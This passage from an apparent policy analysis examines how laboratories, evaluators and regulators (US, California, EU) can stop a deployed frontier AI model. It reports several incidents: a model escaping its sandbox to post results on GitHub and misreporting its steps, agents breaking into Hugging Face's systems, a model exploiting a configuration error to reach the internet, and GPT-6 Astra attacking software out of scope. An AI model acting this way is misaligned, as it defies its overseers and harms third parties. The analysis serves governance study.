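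Deciding to give the order takes longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI introduced for its most capable models when they use tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The whole process should therefore take no more than about an hour from the first sign of trouble. By comparison, Commerce needed most of a day in June, which was fast for a government.

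The laboratory also needs less justification than a government does. It can withdraw its own product on a suspicion, investigate overnight and restore service in the morning, while a government that shuts down a product interferes with someone else's business, and courts and legislators can demand its evidence. The laboratory's freedom to act early is a considerable advantage if most alarms are false, because a body that must first prove the danger will respond too late to the real ones.

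### What customers have agreed to

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which business customers accept, lets the company suspend "any portion or all of the Services" if it "reasonably believes or determines" that there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". Anthropic may also suspend a customer who breaks the law or Anthropic's usage rules, or if supplying the service becomes illegal or materially more expensive. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice and resume service, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

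Individuals have less protection under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which allow the company to "modify, suspend, or discontinue the Services", in whole or in part, "at any time without notice to you". The company says it will try to give reasonable notice before it ends a service, except in urgent situations such as preventing abuse.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks such contracts, quotes a clause that lets OpenAI suspend a user if their use of the services "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else".

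The words "anyone else" in OpenAI's clause cover strangers whom a user might harm. Anthropic's commercial clause has no equivalent. Suppose Anthropic discovers that a model can help attackers break into power stations, and one of its customers is a bank that uses the model only to summarise contracts. The bank has broken no rule, so Anthropic would have to argue that the danger is a risk to its own service. It could probably make that case, and it can in any case end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. In June Anthropic did not need the argument, because the order had made part of the service illegal.

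These clauses allow the laboratory to stop a model but never require it to. They govern only the relationship between the laboratory and its customers, and most of the people a dangerous model might hurt have no agreement with the laboratory.

The terms also allow stops for reasons unrelated to danger. Two examples are the clause on higher costs and Anthropic's ban on using its services to build a competing product. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, because SpaceX had bought the company. SpaceX also owns the Grok models, so OpenAI would have been supplying part of a competitor. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, giving Cursor about eleven weeks' notice.

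OpenAI stated its reason openly. But a laboratory can cut off a customer for safety or for business reasons, and if it cited safety when it cut off a competitor, outsiders would find it hard to check whether that was the real reason. Critics' objection to the government's unexplained letter in June applies here too.

### What the safety frameworks require after release

Laboratories also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do about them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar documents.

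According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In a 2025 version, Anthropic also committed to act promptly if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. If interim measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. This was close to a duty to interrupt a deployed model, although Anthropic itself judged whether the measures were enough.

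On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether to pause now depended on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors as well as on how dangerous its model was. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework".

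Readers disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejected the idea that the old promise had always depended on other companies making equivalent ones. The commenter thought the earlier text clearly presented the promise as unconditional, which would make the change "massive".

In April, Anthropic (2026) added a clarification that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it. Every company already has that freedom, and a pledge is useful only if it removes the freedom to continue. The other change that month allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to help choose its board, to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust can therefore get a second opinion on a dangerous model, but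 this does not give it the power to withdraw the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise deals mainly with the period before release. If there is "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected" for a deployed model, OpenAI commits to checking the information and reviewing the safeguards. The framework has a faster procedure for a rapidly developing risk of severe harm, but most jailbreaks would fall far short of its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

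Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, which it tries to keep as targeted and undisruptive as it can. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board may reverse it, but directors who learn about the danger mostly from the chief executive may be slow to do either.

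OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. OpenAI commits to recording the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. It also has response teams that "take action to mitigate and contain incidents" where necessary. But it does not specify when containment means withdrawing the model and when a new filter is enough.

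Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, similarly required a company governance body to accept a written case that a model was safe before the model's general release. As testing continued after release, Google would update that case and could also update the safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 framework was an early test of how firmly such documents bind a laboratory. In it, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities, the highest level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It held back its largest planned training run but continued with smaller ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also began to revise the framework. On 1 September, in *Path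 to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

OpenAI can fairly say that it followed its plan, since it wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became so capable. But it was revising the rules for such models while it had one of its own ready to launch. Although the framework probably slowed Astra down, it did not hold OpenAI to a standard the company had set before it had a stake in the outcome.

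### Stops that laboratories have chosen

The best-known voluntary withdrawal of a public model followed OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon found that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. By OpenAI's account, the company watched the reaction for two days, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night as a quick fix, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI tried a narrow fix before a broader one, as advocates of laboratory control would hope, and did both without being ordered to.

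On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had earlier disproved a decades-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* reports that researchers told the model to post some results only on the company's Slack, but it spent more than an hour finding weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub. The article adds that in another task the model tried to reach other models' private solutions and reported only isolated steps of what it had done.

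OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It retrained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that tracks each whole session and can end it. Limited internal use then resumed, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. Neither report gives the time OpenAI took to stop the model after the first incident, so the case is better evidence that OpenAI is willing to interrupt a model than that it can do so quickly.

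OpenAI interrupted its researchers' work again after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. According to Help Net Security, it paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It later restored a narrower and more secure way to run code, and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. In mid-August, a significant number of projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were still waiting to resume, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

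On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also cites its decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as an example of pacing its work. These two cases show that the company will accept delay, though neither required customers to give up a service.

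OpenAI's stops in 2026 therefore mainly took up research time and postponed sales. The GPT-4o rollback affected the public, but it left users with a version that many preferred. It is harder for a laboratory to stop a new product that customers want and that has no equal substitute. Anthropic faced that decision in June and, by both sides' accounts, kept Fable 5 running until the government's order arrived. Anthropic may have been right that the flaw was minor, so this does not prove that it kept the model running for the revenue. But the record still contains little evidence of a laboratory giving up a valuable live product on its own initiative.

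### Why a laboratory may wait too long

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, relates OpenAI's complaint that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, therefore proposed common standards, so that companies that take more precautions do not fall behind. Anthropic also delayed the early training of new models by six weeks, though it said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

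The proposal may be sincere, but it weakens the claim that laboratories can decide alone. If a company needs common rules before it can act cautiously, without them it will sometimes be less cautious than it thinks it should be.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk.

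The clause relies on marginal risk, as Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 did in June. That reasoning is reasonable for one company looking at one competitor, but if every laboratory applies it to the others, standards can fall across the industry while each company truthfully says it added little danger. OpenAI's promise to stay above its competitor slows that decline but does not set a minimum standard.

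The laboratory's claim to see what its model is doing is also weaker than it sounds. The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A laboratory must therefore keep spending money to see the danger better than outsiders do, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it has cut back on monitoring.

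Even a well-informed laboratory may misjudge its own product. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had said, before the GPT-4o update, that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because automated tests and user trials looked good. Users may well reward flattery in the short run, so a company that relies on their ratings can mistake a fault for an improvement.

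Outsiders also have trouble finding out how strong a laboratory's internal checks are. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The public cannot easily tell which account is right, and such doubts are one reason Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host embedded outside evaluators.

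### Reputation, liability and staff

Defenders of the laboratories reply that a company has selfish reasons to be careful, because a disaster would damage its reputation far more than a week without one model. This argument is strongest when the harm is obvious and easy to trace, as it was with GPT-4o's flattery, which anyone could show in a screenshot. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's network, the hospital may never learn which model helped, and the company's reputation may not suffer.

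A voluntary stop can also improve a company's reputation. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for taking its long-horizon model offline and candidly explaining why. But he added that "the bad news is that OpenAI doing this was good news", since outsiders could not have counted on it. He also doubted that OpenAI could keep patching individual failures while the model still tended to get around its instructions.

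Legal liability, like reputation, gives Anthropic a reason to stop a model, but its contracts weaken that reason. Its commercial terms generally limit what a business customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer breaks the usage policy and a third party sues over that use, the customer must defend Anthropic. The main remaining risk is a lawsuit from victims who never agreed to any terms and can trace their injury to the model. Anthropic has also disclaimed liability for suspending the service, so it faces little legal risk from customers if it stops a model too early, and lost sales are a stronger reason to hesitate.

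Employees are perhaps the most useful check, because they hear about problems before outsiders do. Any OpenAI employee may report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework or ask for a summary of a model's test results. Anthropic expanded its own reporting channels in early 2026 and has a policy against retaliation. But these channels are mainly for reporting breaches of the company's rules. An employee who thinks a live model should be taken down may find that the framework never required it, and so have no violation to report.

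Staff also lose a tool when a company stops an internal model. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own acceleration. He saw this as a good sign for safety, and it is, because the people who decided gave up something they liked using. It also suggests that employees will not always press for a stop, particularly once their work depends on the model.

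### Cloud hosts as a second private switch

A laboratory that wants to stop its model everywhere may need help from the cloud companies that host it. Anthropic probably knows least about what users are doing on Amazon Bedrock, where it has no access to the accounts that run Claude. Amazon is better placed to notice and stop misuse there.

Amazon could have acted alone in June, when it knew of the jailbreak and was selling Fable 5 on Bedrock. According to the published accounts, it went to the government instead and revoked access only when Anthropic asked. It may have reasoned that stopping the model on Bedrock would achieve little while Anthropic and the other clouds still supplied it, which does limit what any one host can do.

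A host's motives are no purer than a laboratory's. Amazon earns money from Claude, owns part of Anthropic and develops its own models. If Amazon alone had decided to remove Fable 5, Anthropic's customers could reasonably have wondered whether it was protecting the public or its own products. But a host loses less than the laboratory by withdrawing a model, because it can still offer its customers other companies' models.

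Hosts have more power when a laboratory runs its own service on machines rented from them. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend customers if "any vendor" cuts off something it needs to serve them. A cloud company could therefore interrupt Claude for customers who have never dealt with the company, and under those terms those customers would have no claim against Anthropic for their losses.

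## The evaluator's claim to trigger a stop

Outside evaluators can report a danger but can seldom order anything. Two government bodies, CAISI in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), do some of the best-known testing. OpenAI works with both under voluntary agreements, which it describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). These agreements give neither body the power to make the company withdraw a model. The Commerce Department did stop two models in June, but it used export controls and the order came from the Secretary.

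Evaluators have a reasonable argument for more power. They earn nothing from a model's sales, and they look for failures that a company may prefer not to find. A company can also easily set aside a warning, as OpenAI did with its own testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

### What a finding should do

On the mildest view, an evaluator should report its findings to the laboratory, which then decides what to do. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. An attacker could have used them to control the systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI cites this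 work as an example of rapid feedback that helps it fix vulnerabilities.

This kind of cooperation works well when both sides want the same repair. The company has little to fear from the testers, so it can give them early access. But the arrangement gives the testers no recourse if the company disputes their finding, or accepts it and decides to delay the repair.

Others want laboratories to have to answer an evaluator's finding within a set time. The laboratory would still decide whether to stop the model, but it would have to give its reasons in writing, and an official who found them inadequate could intervene.

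The most demanding proposal would require a company to hold a certificate from the evaluator to offer its model. If the evaluator withdrew the certificate, the company would have to take the model down without a separate order. Aviation works roughly like this, except that a public authority decides whether to ground the aircraft. The company would lose money during a dispute, so it would have a strong incentive to resolve it quickly. But a mistaken finding would cut off all its customers at once.

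*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper on dangerous test results, proposed instead that whenever one developer found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, all frontier developers would pause certain research and development until they had analysed the danger and taken adequate precautions. This would partly address OpenAI's complaint that a company that pauses alone falls behind. But pausing research does not by itself interrupt a model the public is already using.

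### Company pledges and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They could see how staff handle an alert, which a tester who only sends prompts to the model could not. But an embedded evaluator could stop a deployed model only if the company had also bound itself to act on the evaluator's findings. A company can usually take back a promise it made alone, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its pledge to pause.

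At the end of September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problem.

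An adverse finding under the Accord therefore cannot stop a model. The board committee could decide to withdraw it as a remedy, but the four commitments do not mention withdrawal or set a deadline. The auditor's task is also narrow, so a company whose controls worked as designed could pass even if the design was too weak for the model.

The companies can choose different auditors and methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories did accept that governments might later write these steps into law, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

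### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over a conflict of interest.

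The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any company to engage a verifier or undergo an audit to deploy a model. An adverse report cannot take a model off the market, and a company that expects a bad report does not have to commission one. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the law would have created a commission to publish both minimum standards and more advanced safety standards for assessing AI systems. The final law omits the commission but may still give companies some reason to arrange an audit, because a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm may treat the fact that an audit took place as relevant evidence.

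AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public state registry may carry out covered AI audits. SB 813 defines these as checks on the controls a system needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor gives its report to the audited company. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General. The summary mentions no penalty for a company that ignores an adverse report, and no power to stop the company's model.

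### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) comes closest to a duty to answer. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Representative Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

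At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and to Commerce's Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad result. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations. Within another seven days, the verifier would give a signed opinion on whether this was enough. The Under Secretary would receive that opinion, with a summary of the findings, within 30 days of the original report.

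A faster procedure would apply if new information overturned an earlier favourable finding. The verifier would have seven days to report the change, and the developer would have seven days to answer.

A developer that failed to answer could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not clearly require developers to adopt the verifier's recommendations. Commerce would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether those rules would bind developers or only verifiers.

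If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The verifier could not stop a deployed model itself, and it issues no certificate that the developer could lose.

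Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law, because capabilities and good practice change. Fathom, which also proposed SB 813 according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), adds that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate. Competition may also weaken those methods if developers look for the least demanding verifier, so the quality of verification depends heavily on how readily Commerce revokes licences.

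Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes would let a verifier stop a model.

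July's text barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits. Trahan's new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, which leaves more room for state measures such as Illinois's SB 315.

### Amazon as a test of independence

Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it, so it would probably not qualify as Anthropic's independent auditor under any of these laws. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer from hiring a firm for its annual compliance audit if either had a financial interest in the other. AB 1405 bars auditors whose financial or business ties would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

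Yet Amazon's researchers had found a real bypass, which Anthropic later blocked. A rule that barred companies with a conflict of interest from reporting would have suppressed a useful finding.

Amazon also had conflicting interests. It might have gained from the withdrawal of Fable 5 as a competitor, but it stood to lose as a shareholder and reseller, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the report was right. It would be more useful to know whether an evaluator without those ties had got the same result, but the public record does not show that any did before the June order.

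This suggests that anyone should be able to report a danger, but an evaluator whose findings have legal consequences should have to meet strict independence rules. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this division. A member of the public could confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to Commerce, although officials would not have to review the report. But the definition covers events such as stolen weights, loss of control and actual catastrophic harm, so a jailbreak that had hurt nobody would probably not qualify. Amazon could instead have taken its report to Anthropic's licensed verifier, who might have treated it as new information and used the seven-day procedure.

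### What followed from the Astra findings

AISI also had an alarming result in September 2026, from testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The tests ran in a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model attacked software outside the scope of its task. It completed a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

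Around the same time, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* attributes that decision to OpenAI's own tests, in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope or accurately tell users what it had done. AISI's findings on the earlier model raised a similar concern and may have influenced the decision. There is no report that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6 Astra itself because of AISI's results.

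Leaving GPT-6 Astra in service was defensible. AISI had tested the underlying model, whereas the public used it with safeguards designed to block this behaviour. AISI also acknowledged that the model might have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation. But it thought the model might attempt the same things outside a simulation, and warned that monitoring may become less reliable as models improve.

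A duty to answer would have been useful here because OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why its safeguards were adequate for a model with this tendency. Under a certificate scheme, the evaluator would have had to decide whether a test without safeguards should count against a product that has them. If such tests counted, many capable models might lose their certificates, including some that are reasonably safe in the form the public uses.

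In December AISI reported on a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with advice to defenders, such as taking old systems offline. OpenAI said the public version, released two weeks earlier, had stricter limits and required separate verification for cybersecurity functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian's. The reported response was to strengthen possible targets' defences while the model stayed available.

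### Access and payment

The firm under test often decides what the evaluator may see. An evaluator may fear losing early access to the next model if it publishes an embarrassing result, which gives it a reason to soften its conclusions.

The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would have to describe any material limit on that access in their reports. A developer could still impose narrow confidentiality rules, which is reasonable because a leaked account of a safeguard's weaknesses could help attackers. The bill would allow tighter restrictions in the separate annual audit, including limits on taking notes.

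Payment is harder to fix. SB 813 lets a verifier accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same ban for annual audits, and would leave detailed rules on verifiers' funding to Commerce. These rules prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but a verifier can still hope that a satisfied client will hire it again.

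A publicly funded body such as AISI avoids that problem, though it still needs the laboratory's cooperation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. A verifier that expected this check would have less reason to please its client.

### Test conditions and false alarms

Results also depend heavily on how evaluators set up their tests. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error in the Zero Energy test started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, although without login credentials. AISI's simulated network also had no security team watching for attacks. A laboratory could fairly object if such a result automatically removed its model from the market.

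Evaluators can reply by varying the conditions and publishing the limits of their tests, as AISI did. In the September study, it rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks. Ambiguity in the instructions therefore probably doesn't explain all the original results. Evaluators can also underestimate the danger. AISI thinks its tests understate what the Astra models can do, and CAISI at first dismissed the ChatGPT Agent flaws.

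The lack of common standards remains a serious objection. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason in testimony on an earlier draft, according to Citizen Portal. Her argument seems stronger against giving auditors power over models than against registering them, because registration at least lets the state remove bad auditors. If two competent auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, a certificate from either is a weak basis for deciding whether millions of people may use it.

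Evaluators also risk little by raising a false alarm. The laboratory and its customers would bear the immediate loss, while a public institute might suffer only some embarrassment. The FRONTIER Act may even encourage excessive caution. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. A verifier worried about its licence could therefore recommend more safeguards than a model needs.

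The bill would bar verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations and require a responsible person to sign each report. It would also make a verifier immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. That immunity doesn't seem to cover a false alarm, when no catastrophe has happened, so a developer might still be able to sue. But the threat of a lawsuit could also discourage justified warnings. Evaluators who report in good faith are easier to protect if someone else must review their findings before a model goes offline.

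## The regulator's claim under statute

An evaluator's finding is easier to act on if another body has to review it first, and a regulator is the obvious candidate. A statute would set out in advance when the regulator may order a stop, what procedure it must follow and who can overturn its decision. The European Union has had powers of this kind over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Members of the US Congress have proposed several such statutes, but none is law.

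### The case for a standing regulator

Published rules would have helped both sides in June. If a statute had set a threshold, Anthropic could have tested Fable 5 against it before the launch, and officials could have cited it when critics accused them of punishing the company. A rule that every large laboratory had to meet would also ease OpenAI's complaint that a careful company falls behind its competitors.

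A permanent body can also hire and keep people who understand models. After the June order, outsiders never learned what BIS or CAISI had concluded about the risk from Fable 5. A regulator with its own testers would have to issue the judgement under its own name. If it also had to give written reasons, the company could challenge them on appeal. The regulator could also act for people a model might harm who have no contract with the company.

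Some laboratories have asked for such a power. In its protest against the June order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing that same month, in response to Trump's executive order, which had made testing voluntary. An established laboratory may gain from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, so support from outside the industry is stronger evidence. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). He wanted the federal government to be able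 to act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe.

### The EU's path from an alert to a withdrawal

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. The Act classifies the most advanced models as having "systemic risk" and requires their providers to assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

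A stop can begin with the Act's scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it "has reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. At least a simple majority of the panel must agree, according to the implementing rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. It does not oblige the Commission to act, but the Commission may then use its other powers after informing the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

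Next, the Commission can use Article 91 to request the technical records that a provider must keep, and any further information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The panel can also ask the Commission to make such a request.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model after consulting the Board. It can test to check compliance if the information it has gathered is "insufficient", or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular following a qualified alert". The Commission may demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and may appoint outside experts. It can fine a provider that refuses, which an outside evaluator working under a voluntary agreement cannot do.

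Article 93 contains the power to stop a model. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of the following:

- take appropriate measures to comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright;
- implement mitigation measures, if the AI Office's own testing of the model has led to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
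- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The article requires a serious and substantiated concern only for mitigation measures. For a withdrawal, it requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. Its literal wording therefore lets the Commission remove a model on less evidence than it needs to require a better filter. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably find a withdrawal unnecessary if a filter would be enough. In an emergency, however, the wording appears to let the Commission request a withdrawal without first receiving an alert from the panel or doing its own evaluation.

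In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply and a recall takes back what customers already have. For a hosted model the two are nearly the same, because users lose access as soon as the provider stops serving it.

The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests any of these measures. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Anthropic's June promises to the Commerce Department served a similar purpose, but the department had no comparable procedure for making them binding.

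The provider's procedural rights come from Article 94, which applies Article 18 of a 2019 EU regulation on product safety enforcement. The authority must state the "exact grounds" of its decision and tell the provider without delay how, and by when, it can challenge the decision. Before acting, the authority must give the provider at least 10 working days to be heard, unless the matter is too urgent. Ten working days is two weeks, so in a case like the one in June, the outcome would depend on whether the Commission could justify using the exception.

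Article 93 refers to requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. That is a large sum, but it may not be enough to make a laboratory comply if it earns much more than that in Europe. The Commission cannot switch off a server in Virginia, so it relies on the provider's wish to avoid the fine and keep its European business.

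### National authorities and products built on models

National authorities have a separate power over AI systems, meaning the products that use AI rather than the models inside them. Under Article 79, as it stood in April 2026, an authority must evaluate a system when it has "sufficient reason" to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it must require the operator to correct the fault, withdraw the system or recall it within at most 15 working days.

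If the operator fails to act in time, the authority must itself prohibit or restrict the system on its national market. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, who have three months to object, or 30 days if the system does something the Act bans outright. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other states' authorities must take appropriate action against the system.

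This power seldom applies to a laboratory's own chatbot. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise ChatGPT, while a German authority could act against a recruitment tool that a German firm built on an OpenAI model. Removing that tool would not interrupt the model for anyone else.

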